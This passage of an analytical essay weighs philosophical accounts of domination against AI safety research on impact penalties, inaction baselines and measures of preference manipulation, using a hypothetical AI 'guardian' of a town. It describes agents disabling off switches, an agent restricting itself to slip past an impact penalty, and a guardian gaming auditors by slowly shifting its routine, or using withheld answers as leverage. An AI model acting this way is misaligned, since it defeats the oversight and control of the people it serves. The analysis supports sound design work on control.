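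Carter and Kramer also count the combinations of actions a person can perform, rather than single actions. A slave may be able to go to market and may be able to stop bowing to his master, but he can't do both if the master would lock him in for not bowing. Having to keep his master happy therefore deprives him of many combinations of actions, although he can still perform each action on its own.

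This account explains most real masters well. Kramer accepts its implication for an unusual master, a gentle giant who could overpower everybody but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. The giant needs no flattery and almost certainly won't interfere, so no combination of his neighbours' actions is at risk.

Pettit answers that if freedom depends on the probability of interference, a slave who charms his master makes himself freer. He thinks that having to please the powerful is a sign of being unfree, and that doing it well can't make someone free. Carter and Kramer can reply that the slave has still lost every set of actions that doesn't include charming his master. That reply doesn't cover a master who is kind by nature and wants nothing in return, and Pettit considers that master's slave unfree too.

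Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. They want protection to be as reliable as possible in every situation where a powerful person might turn hostile, however unlikely that situation is. The difference between the two sides is easier to see if we split the probability that someone overrides a vote into two factors:

$$P(\text{override}) = P(\text{wants to}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{wants to})$$

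Suppose the guardian wants to override one vote in a thousand and always succeeds, while a rich landowner wants to override every vote but the courts stop him 999 times in a thousand. For any single vote, the chance of wanting to override it multiplied by the chance of succeeding is 0.001 in both cases, so Carter and Kramer would treat the two threats as equal, other things being the same. Pettit looks at the chance of succeeding, and by that measure the council has good protection against the landowner and none against the guardian. Since perfect protection is impossible, Pettit asks for enough that people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test.

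If powerful people usually use their power, the two accounts will mostly agree about who is free. Carter (2008) noted in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that the accounts could agree because they pick out the same thing, or because they pick out different things that tend to occur together. A guardian would be an unusually clear test, because its builders would be trying to combine enormous power with a very low chance of using it. What we know about how slave owners and kings behave may not apply to it.

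### Three masters and a jogger

Simpson objects that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody can be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. In one version, one master is eager to attack, but the other two refuse to help. The slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could change his mind. In another version, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because nothing outside the masters' wills protects him and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them.

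Other people could overpower any one of us if they joined forces. The police can protect us from a gang, but then we need protection from the state, and for that Pettit relies on the people's ability to resist it together. Simpson turns this into a dilemma. If people who haven't yet joined forces already have the power to resist the government, they also have the power to crush any one citizen. If they don't have that power, nobody controls the government, and it dominates everyone.

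Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has a power only if it is ready to act. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people living nearby could attack her. Two random neighbours don't dominate her, even if both would like to attack. To dominate her, each would also have to know that the other wanted to, and they would need a shared plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a decent society it is risky even to ask someone to join an attack. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South of the early twentieth century might all know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would help throw him out. In that case they dominated him even if they let him stay.

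The reply works for the jogger and for most strangers in a café, but it is less convincing for three masters who see each other every day. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters, but they attribute this to the probability that the masters will become able to act together. They don't call it domination until that happens. Probability therefore still matters to the slave, though republicans don't use it to decide whether he is free. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

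Simpson concludes that freedom must sometimes rest on other people's self-restraint. He would accept neighbours who leave the jogger alone because they think attacking her would be wrong. Lovett and Pettit insist that self-restraint doesn't remove domination where a real power exists.

None of this helps a single guardian pass Pettit's test, because it can act alone. Its builders could split the power among three machines so that no one machine could override the town, but that would help only if the machines had difficulty coordinating. Three copies of the same program might predict one another very well, which would make them more like the café customers than the jogger's neighbours.

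### A guardian that could override anything

Suppose a guardian can override any town council vote and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overriding each one. As long as it overrides nothing and nobody changes a vote because of it, a test that compares actual decisions finds no influence. Frankfurt's argument partly supports this result, because it implies that the councillors deserve full credit or blame for what they decided for their own reasons.

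For Carter and Kramer, the town is almost completely free in any single vote. It is less free to carry out long plans. If the council votes 50 times a year and the chances are independent, the probability that the guardian overrides at least one vote in twenty years is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A plan that needs all thousand votes to stand is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each vote seems safe. Someone also has to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance of an override. If the guardian has let a thousand ordinary votes stand, its rate of overriding such votes is probably below about three in a thousand. That record is little evidence of how it would treat a vote to scrap the flood defences, because the council has never held one.

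The guardian could also lower the probability of interference without giving up any power, by persuading the council never to want anything the guardian would forbid. The probability would fall to zero, and the town would count as freer than before. A measure of influence would detect the persuasion if its baseline were a town the guardian had never tried to persuade. The clause therefore needs to limit influence as well as vetoes.

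Simpson would count the guardian's restraint in its favour if the restraint were reliable enough. He thinks Kramer's giant can't show that republican freedom is impossible, partly because no such giant exists in our world. That reason would no longer hold if a guardian were built, because the guardian would be such a giant.

Pettit would say that the guardian dominates the town in every decision, and that reducing one in a thousand to one in a billion changes nothing. Training the guardian to dislike interfering would only make it a kinder master. To end the domination, the town would have to control the guardian, or its builders would have to make it unable to interfere outside its protective task. The alcohol key arrangement shows what control could look like. A town that knew about its guardian could instruct it to block any vote to dismantle the flood defences until a second vote a year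 later, and could cancel that instruction at any time. The guardian would then limit the council's options without dominating it.

That works only if the guardian can't refuse to be controlled. An AI strong enough to stop any army could probably also stop a town from switching it off. If it could, the town would control it only with its permission. The guardian's record can't show whether it would let the town switch it off if nobody has ever tried.

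## Doing nothing as the baseline

A town can't learn from a guardian's record how it would act in situations that have never come up, so the guardian's builders would want to design restraint into it. From about 2017 to 2021, AI safety researchers worked on a smaller version of this problem. They wanted an agent to finish its task without needlessly changing anything else, such as a robot that carries a box across a room without breaking a vase in its path. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so they looked for a general penalty on impact. To measure impact, they had to compare the agent's world with a baseline, which was usually a world in which the agent does nothing.

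A non-interference clause seems to require comparing what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. But "doing nothing" turned out to have more than one meaning, and each one, when used as the baseline, gave the agents an unwanted incentive.

### Task reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At time *t* the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and it receives

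$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s′* is the baseline state, and *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The weight β sets how much the deviation matters. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough to stop a robot from walking through a vase to save a moment, but small enough to let it break the eggs it needs for an omelette. Most proposals in the field fit this form, according to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021).

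Researchers tried three baseline states. The number in brackets is the time from which the imagined agent does nothing.

| Baseline | Symbol | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction from the start | $s_t^{(0)}$ | The world now, if the agent had never done anything |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The world now, if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

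The designer also has to choose *d*. One option is to ask how easily the agent could get back to the baseline state, but then any irreversible act earns the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which averages over all possible states how much harder they have become to reach:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\ R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big)$$

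Here *N* is the number of possible states. $R(x; s)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state *s*, 0 if it can't get there from *x*, and usually something in between. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a similar measure, attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could do at a set of arbitrary goals.

These measures cover options, which a test of actual decisions misses, but only the agent's own options. A guardian that took a power from the council for itself could still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability would not penalize it.

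### Sushi, vases and an open door

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as a deviation no matter who ate it. Agents that combined this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility learned to take the dish away from the customer, and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted. With either inaction baseline, the agents scored close to 1, because the customer also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

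The researchers call this failure interference. A guardian with the starting-state baseline would try to keep the town's views as they were on the day it arrived. If the council later dropped its plans for a levee because the harbour had closed and there was less to protect, the guardian would have an incentive to persuade the council to revive them.

In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. Under several versions of the penalty, agents learned to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put it back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. Stepwise inaction prevented offsetting in every version because it penalizes each change only once,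 when the agent earns the reward.

Offsetting would be clearly wrong for a guardian. Suppose that during a flood the guardian rescues forty residents who would have drowned if it had done nothing. Their later votes make the town's decisions differ from the baseline. A guardian penalized for that difference would have an incentive to offset it, perhaps by persuading the survivors not to vote.

Another test gave the agent a way to disable its off switch. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the penalty covered only lost options, but left it alone if the penalty also covered gained options. A town that wanted to keep control of its guardian would therefore need to consider the deviation measure as well as the baseline.

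All of these worlds are tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. People would disagree about what would happen if a guardian did nothing.

Stepwise inaction did best in these tests, but it handles delayed effects poorly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing a moment later won't save the vase, so by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the designer simulates the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compares the results. The agent then receives the penalty for the broken vase when it lets go.

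That remedy also has a gap, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) with an agent that has to go to the shop. It must open the door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. It would have a reason if the baseline were inaction from the start, because the door is never opened in that baseline and the vase doesn't break.

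A town's reliance on its guardian is a delayed effect of this kind. If a rescue led people to neglect the old river wall, a guardian with the stepwise baseline might be penalized once, at the time of the rescue. After that, every baseline would include the neglect, and the guardian would gain nothing by encouraging the town to repair the wall.

The 2020 paper went back to inaction from the start and changed what the agent earns. Alongside its task reward, the agent receives a bonus for remaining able to carry out other tasks later. On its own, this bonus would bring back interference, since some future task might need the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagined a reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, while the real agent works. A future task *i* pays out only when both agents have reached its goal. If they need $N_i(s_T)$ and $N_i(s'_T)$ steps, the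 task is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\right]$$

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later success worth less. The real agent gains nothing by being better placed than the reference agent, so saving the sushi doesn't pay.

This also gave them a formal definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the bonus is the only reward. They proved that their bonus creates no such incentive in environments without chance events. In the Sushi environment, agents that computed the bonus exactly interfered once per episode without the baseline policy and never with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the rates were 0.64 without the baseline policy and 0.05 with it.

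Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of baseline policy for later work. They meant it to describe what happens by default, including bad outcomes, because the agent doesn't cause them and "they don't count as side effects of the agent's actions". This is reasonable for a robot in a sushi restaurant, where customers would eat lunch without it. But if a town neglects its river because a guardian is watching, the guardian's presence causes the default.

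Lindner and colleagues doubted that either inaction baseline handled offsetting well, because inaction from the start encourages both good and bad offsetting, while stepwise inaction encourages neither. Closing the door is good offsetting, since opening it was only a means to the task. Putting the vase back on the belt is bad, since it defeats the purpose of the task. Rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done would discourage it from putting the vase back, but would also give it a reason to avoid being shut down. A guardian rewarded for each year without a drowning would always have that reason, because its task is never finished.

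They also pointed out that small actions can have large, unpredictable effects. If nearly everything an agent does changes the world, a high β stops it from acting at all, while a low β allows real damage. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at foreseeing consequences. A very capable guardian might foresee that even a flood warning would change a few votes on unrelated matters, and it would need some way to tell which of those changes were important.

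### An agent that ties its own hands

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Stuart Armstrong described another way to escape the penalty. A robot on a grid earns a reward *r* the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single extra goal, standing on a red button. The robot gets no reward for reaching the red button, but it is penalized whenever a move changes how well it could do so.

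From *n* squares away, reaching the red button is worth $\gamma^n$, so a step towards it costs $\gamma^{n-1} - \gamma^n$. Over a whole walk most of these terms cancel, and only the nearest and farthest points matter. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps. It begins and ends seven squares from the red button and passes within three, which makes it worth

$$\gamma^8 r - 2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

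A detour of 46 steps goes as far as 30 squares away and is worth $\gamma^{46} r - 2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$. With γ = 0.8 and *r* = 3, the direct route is worth 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 and the detour about −0.42, so the robot does best by staying where it is.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a long time, without using up a turn. The red button lies to the south, so the block makes that goal harder to reach, and the robot receives a single penalty for this. The penalty is at most $\gamma^7$, or 0.21, because that was the goal's full value from the starting square. Until the block ends, the robot can't reach the red button from any square, so walking past it no longer changes anything and adds no penalty. The direct route is now worth at least 0.50 − 0.21 = 0.29, so the robot takes it.

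The robot gave up the option of moving south, which it was never going to use, and this changed what the penalty could detect. Armstrong calls such an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would accept some loss to restrict its own later choices. The other two baselines have the same weakness. Under them, the imagined robot stays seven squares from the red button, and the real one gains by making sure it could never get there in fewer than seven steps.

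Measuring impact by the best an agent could do is flawed because the agent can change that by changing itself. Suppose auditors scored a guardian by how easily it could seize the town hall. Collecting private files on the councillors would normally raise its score. But a guardian with no interest in the town hall could first disable the robots it would need for a takeover, then collect the files with little effect on its score.

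### When people already rely on it

In the grid worlds, the "do nothing" action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This would not hold for a guardian, because a council treats a silent guardian differently from one that is off. Lindner and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment, so an undeployed AI is a slightly different baseline from an inactive one. For a guardian in the levee example, the difference is larger, at 0.90 against 0.40.

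Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that a stepwise baseline would let the agent spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Using inaction from the start as the baseline doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human when the car was already moving.

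One inaction baseline is like a driver who never left the garage, and the other is like a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel. The difference is that people near the moving car expect its driver to steer. A guardian that falls silent after twenty years of answering questions is much more like the sleeping driver, because the town expected the answers to continue and stopped training hydrologists.

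Auditors could instead compare what the guardian does with what people expected it to do. The expected behaviour is still a counterfactual, and people base their expectations largely on the guardian's past behaviour.

Robert Nozick ran into this problem in a 1969 essay on coercion, when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), he held that a threat is a proposal that gives an action worse consequences than it would normally have. But "normally" could refer to what people predict will happen or to what morality requires. The two agree when a robber demands your money or your life, because you expect not to be shot and nobody should shoot you. They disagree in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he won't beat the slave tomorrow if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. This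 is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

With a guardian, the baselines can disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose it has answered the council's questions every morning for years, and now says it will continue only if the council builds the levee. The council predicted more answers, so measured against that prediction, this is a threat. But the guardian's duty is to prevent drownings. If it never owed anyone answers, the same proposal is an offer by the moral baseline. The inaction baseline also treats stopping as harmless, because to stop answering is to do nothing.

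The predicted course seems the better guide here, because the town has made plans that depend on the answers. Under a clause based only on what the guardian owed, the guardian could turn any habit it had encouraged into leverage. But the predicted course can't settle every case, and Frankfurt objected that it is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. A guardian that gives shorter answers in a busy year may also be only making a poorer offer.

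Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which removes what the person making the proposal contributes. With a guardian, it is hard to know how much to remove. We could remove only this morning's announcement, in which case the council would still expect an answer tomorrow, or all the guardian's years of answers, in which case the council would still have its hydrologists.

### Default decisions since 2025

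More recently, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defined the harm of an AI's decision relative to a default decision. The paper showed that an observer can't work out from behaviour alone how harmful the AI believes its decisions to be. So even after settling on a default, someone auditing a guardian would need to know more than what it did.

In medicine, the natural default is the treatment that doctors already use. Under a definition that *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) describes and argues against, a new treatment $a_2$ is harmful if some patients would have done better on the existing standard of care, $a_1$:

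$$P(Y^{a_2} < Y^{a_1}) > 0$$

A clinical trial can't measure this probability directly, because no patient receives both treatments. If half the patients recover on each treatment, the new one may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed half of them and cured the other half. The trial can only put bounds on the probability. The paper contrasts this definition with an "interventionist" one that doesn't require knowing how each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related.

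The levee figures have the same gap. When the guardian's answer raises the probability of a levee from 0.40 to 0.60, it may have changed a fifth of the votes from "no" to "yes" and left the rest as they were. But the figures would be the same if it had reversed every vote, because the 0.60 who would have voted "no" would now vote "yes". A guardian could therefore change many decisions in both directions while its average influence stayed near zero.

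*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions instead of using a fixed default. Given any two actions, it looks at the share of people who would have done better under the one that works worse on average. This avoids having to call one action normal, but the result depends on which pair someone chooses to compare.

The older penalties are still in use. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds an agent's goals from five parts in strict order of priority, including deference to humans and keeping the off switch accessible. Another part is a version of the attainable utility penalty, which therefore doesn't have to define non-interference by itself.

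### A guardian that sets its own default

Doctors decide the standard of care, and a company with a new drug has to accept it. For a guardian, there may be no outside authority to set the baseline, because its default policy is whatever it normally does. The guardian can therefore reduce the score for either silence or a daily answer to zero by making that behavior routine.

The AI could also change the routine slowly. Suppose a silent guardian starts to publish a short weekly note on the river, which raises the probability of a levee from 0.40 to 0.41. After a month the note is routine, and the guardian adds a line about flood damage, which raises the probability to 0.42. If it makes a change like this every month, the probability after twenty changes is 0.60, the same as after a full answer. Auditors who compared each new note with the previous month's routine would never have found an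 influence above 0.01, and nothing would stop the guardian from going past 0.60.

The best defence is probably to have someone other than the guardian set the default in advance, and to treat every change to it as an action by the guardian. The notes would then add up to +0.20 when measured against the original silence. The council would also get notice before the guardian stopped a service the council relied on. But the people who set the default might ask the guardian for advice, since it would know more than anyone about what each routine would do.

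Measuring against a fixed default also leaves out the influence of the default itself. If the rule prescribes silence, the guardian's score doesn't include the fall from 0.90 to 0.40, because the council is relying on a guardian that is behaving exactly as prescribed. If the rule prescribes a daily answer, it must specify which answer. One truthful reply might begin with the cost of the levee and another with the flooded shops, and they could easily lead to different votes. If the rule only required an answer, the guardian could choose the reply that led to the vote it preferred and still score zero.

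## Preferences as they would have changed anyway

The side-effect penalties compare states of the world, which suits objects such as vases, but people's preferences change with or without an AI. A town may lose interest in its levee after a run of dry summers or after a talk with the guardian. Applying a non-interference clause requires distinguishing these causes. The most explicit definition of influence on preferences comes from Micah Carroll and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. It compares how people's preferences develop around an AI with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

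### A feed of random content

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a website shows each user. Companies increasingly train these programs to maximize engagement, such as clicks, over a long period. A program can then increase engagement by changing what users like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

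The researchers' ideal comparison was an "omniscient" user who could see and take in all the content and choose freely. No such user exists, so they simulated users who see a random selection instead. They called the resulting changes in preferences natural preference shifts, and described them as an approximation to having no recommender. But having an omniscient user and having no recommender are different baselines, much like the 0.75 and the 0.90 in the levee table.

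To turn the comparison into a penalty, let $x_t$ be the item a user picks at time *t* and $u_t$ the user's preferences, both written as vectors, so that the product $x_t^\top u_t$ is high when the item suits the user. Let $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ be the preferences the same user would have had with the random feed. The gap between the two is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

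The gap is large when the feed suits the preferences the user has developed much better than those the user would have had anyway. A second version uses the user's initial preferences instead. The researchers then trained a recommender to score well on all three sets of preferences, weighted equally.

The test used simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users were more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their tastes were near 80° or 270°. Their tastes also drifted towards whatever would be convenient given the content they expected to see. The table gives average scores for three of the recommenders, with totals calculated from unrounded figures. The short-sighted recommender maximized only immediate engagement.

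| Engagement, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferences users actually had | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The preferences they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender pushed users into one small region of the circle and got the most engagement. The penalty cut that engagement by about 30 percent and kept users much closer to the two comparison paths. These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, the penalty still raised the total, from 3.36 to 15.52.

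The rise in the total is weak evidence for the baseline, because the penalized recommender learned to maximize that total. The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-term recommender could gain by shifting tastes, and they didn't claim that the results would apply to real people. The simulation does show that a recommender can respect such a baseline and still engage its users, if someone can estimate the baseline.

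It also shows that a random feed differs from having no recommender. Users' tastes drifted under the random feed too, but in the opposite direction from the other feeds. A random feed removes the recommender's choices but leaves the catalogue, and people adapt to what the catalogue contains. Without a recommender, they would search or ask a friend. For a guardian, the equivalent of a random feed would be to answer the council with a random page from its library. The councillors would probably look for a meaning in the page, and if the guardian had written the library, the baseline would also include its influence.

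Another gap is that the penalty measures changes of taste only through the items people pick. If a recommender reversed someone's politics and then went back to showing cat videos, which the person would have enjoyed just as much without the change, *D* would stop growing.

Earlier recommenders have also influenced real users, so their current preferences can't serve as an uninfluenced baseline. Carroll and colleagues proposed using one model to infer a user's original preferences from later choices and another to predict how those preferences would have changed under a different feed. They were hopeful about such predictions if the data came from many different recommenders. A town that has only ever had one guardian, which has always behaved the same way, has no such data.

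### Reward functions that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the idea in a general form. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Their model has a family of them, $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state θ. The cognitive state covers whatever in a person's head affects their judgement of the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change the outside world *s*, the cognitive state, or both:

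$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The researchers assume that the AI has an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Over *H* steps, the person passes through a sequence of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over these sequences when the AI follows its inaction policy. A policy π influences the person's reward function if it produces any other distribution:

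$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximizes it has influence in this sense, even if the AI gains nothing from the influence. For example, an objective that rewarded an agent only for acting at random would create such an incentive if the random acts happened to change people's minds. Other researchers count only influence that the agent can use to raise its reward, but Carroll and colleagues preferred the broader and more cautious definition.

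The main example is a feed that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates a step −100 if the feed shows him one and 10 if it does nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure 100. If the feed then does nothing, he returns to his original preferences.

Suppose the feed maximizes real-time reward, which means that Bob's opinion at each moment decides the score for that moment. Over *H* steps, constant exposure earns

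$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

and doing nothing earns 10*H*. Exposure loses by 0 to 20 over two steps but wins by 100 to 30 over three, so influence pays from the third step. A feed that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

Bob's original objection should arguably weigh more, since he might rate the first exposure at −10,000 if he could see what was coming. But the converted Bob could raise his own numbers in return, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from either Bob is worth the same, an assumption philosophers and economists dispute.

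Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the first nudge, but then becomes energetic and welcomes every later one. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, though most people would like the trainer better than Bob's feed. The paper concludes that the formal structure alone may not reveal which influence is legitimate. The definition can therefore show that a guardian influenced the council, but not whether the council should object.

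### Natural change as a target or a limit

A comparison of eight objectives an AI might pursue when people change includes natural shifts reward, which judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. An AI with this objective can still influence people badly, even though it can't alter the standard it has to meet and so seems to have no reason to change them.

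In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would be miserable. Without the AI, he would never find out what a poet's life is like, so he would go on wanting to write. An AI that serves the preferences he would have had without it therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there despite his misery.

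A stricter objective lets the AI maximize real-time reward, but only with policies that leave the distribution of cognitive states exactly as it would be under the natural evolution, where the AI does nothing. This rules out influence by definition, along with nearly every useful action. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left was to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues then tried to allow influence that nobody could object to. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

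$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the policy's total expected reward as judged from θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose a policy it couldn't improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. The rule extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which asks that people approve of a nudge both before and after it.

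Each possible self has a veto, so disagreement leads to inaction. Over three steps, the original Bob scores constant exposure at −300 and inaction at 30, and the converted Bob's enthusiasm cannot outweigh that, however strong it is. The rule also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. It still permits some influence, though not always the desirable kind. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and aims for two. The best policy is to make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. The researchers marked that result as hard to assess.

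The rule is especially restrictive for a persuasive guardian, because it gives a veto to every cognitive state that some policy of the AI could bring about. The more the AI could talk people into, the more possible selves it would have to satisfy. But the AI could exploit the comparison with inaction. If the council badly needs to know the flood risk, every councillor may prefer a slanted answer to silence. No one would then veto the slanted answer, and the second step would reject it only if some other answer were at least as good for every possible self and better for at least one.

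### When nature includes the guardian

For a guardian, the 2024 definition has the same weakness as the other inaction baselines. It counts the guardian's silence as no influence, and the council's reliance on a rescuer is already part of what it treats as the council's natural evolution.

Carroll and colleagues describe the aim of unambiguous desirability as "unambiguously better outcomes than the status quo of the system not existing", but their formula compares the policy with a system that exists and does nothing. These two baselines give different results for the levee, 0.90 against 0.40. The model can't represent that difference because every policy starts from the same initial state, in which the council has already heard of the guardian.

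The researchers call a person's reward function uninfluenceable if every policy available to the AI leads to the natural evolution. In an extreme case, a council might be so confident of rescue that nothing the guardian says can revive its interest in flood defences. The councillors would then count as uninfluenceable with respect to levees, even though they lost interest because the guardian exists.

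Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a "do nothing" action can be hard to define in practice. In one of their examples, a website can show ordinary news or clickbait. They treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, but call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study whether social media amplifies certain content also disagree about the baseline, and have compared algorithms with newest-first feeds, other algorithms, random posts and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues still think the inaction policy is useful for theory, and advise more caution about influence where it is especially hard to define. That advice is sensible for designers, but an auditor still lacks a baseline to subtract from the observed change in preferences.

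A clause based on this model would also have to say where a councillor's mind ends and the outside world begins. Suppose the guardian buys up all the clay near the river, and the council drops the levee because it is now too expensive. If beliefs about prices belong to the cognitive state, as the researchers' description suggests, the purchase influenced the councillors, but so did every truthful weather report. If only deeper preferences count, the guardian can change any vote by changing the facts, and this won't count as influence as long as it leaves people's values alone.

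### How much difference is too much?

The 2024 definition classifies a guardian as having influenced the council or not, without measuring how much. A guardian that raises the probability of a levee from 0.40 to 0.41 by changing a few minds has influenced the council, and so has one that raises it to 1. Even a rescue would count as influence, because of what the survivors go on to think. A guardian required to avoid all influence could therefore comply only by letting people drown.

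Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticize the model along these lines in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that unambiguous desirability would often recommend inaction, which makes alignment trivial. They overstate this slightly in writing that inaction always satisfies the full rule. Inaction always passes the veto test, but the second step discards it if another policy is better for some possible self and worse for none. Still, they are right that there may be no such policy for people whose possible selves conflict.

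Their alternative is to measure how far an AI moves people and set limits. For a policy π and a reference policy $\pi_0$, the distance at time *t* is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where *d* is a chosen measure of distance between average preferences. The distance may never exceed a cap, $\delta_{\max}$, and the sum of the distances over time may not exceed a budget, *B*. The reference policy depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be what a human tutor would do.

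This freedom would help a guardian, because the reference could be a policy of rescuing people and otherwise keeping quiet, so rescues would no longer count as breaches. The cap would also limit the effect of weekly notes that raised the levee's probability by 0.01 a month. If a cap of 0.05 applied to that probability instead of the councillors' preferences, it would allow five monthly increases and forbid the sixth, provided the reference stayed at the original silence.

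The budget works less well for a guardian that never leaves. If one remark permanently moves the probability by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 every month from then on, and a budget of 1 runs out after 100 months even if the guardian never speaks again. Starting a new budget with a new baseline every few years would bring back the problem of the shifting routine.

Comparing averages also hides changes that cancel out, as in the medical trials, whereas the yes-or-no test would detect them. If the guardian split an undecided council into two equal and opposite camps, Δ would be zero. A safer measure would compare whole distributions, for example by the largest difference in the probability of any event. For a single vote, this is the difference between 0.60 and 0.40, but for the divided council it would be large.

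Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the reference policy open. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A guardian that stayed close to the baseline there would help preserve the damage.

### Other people's assistants

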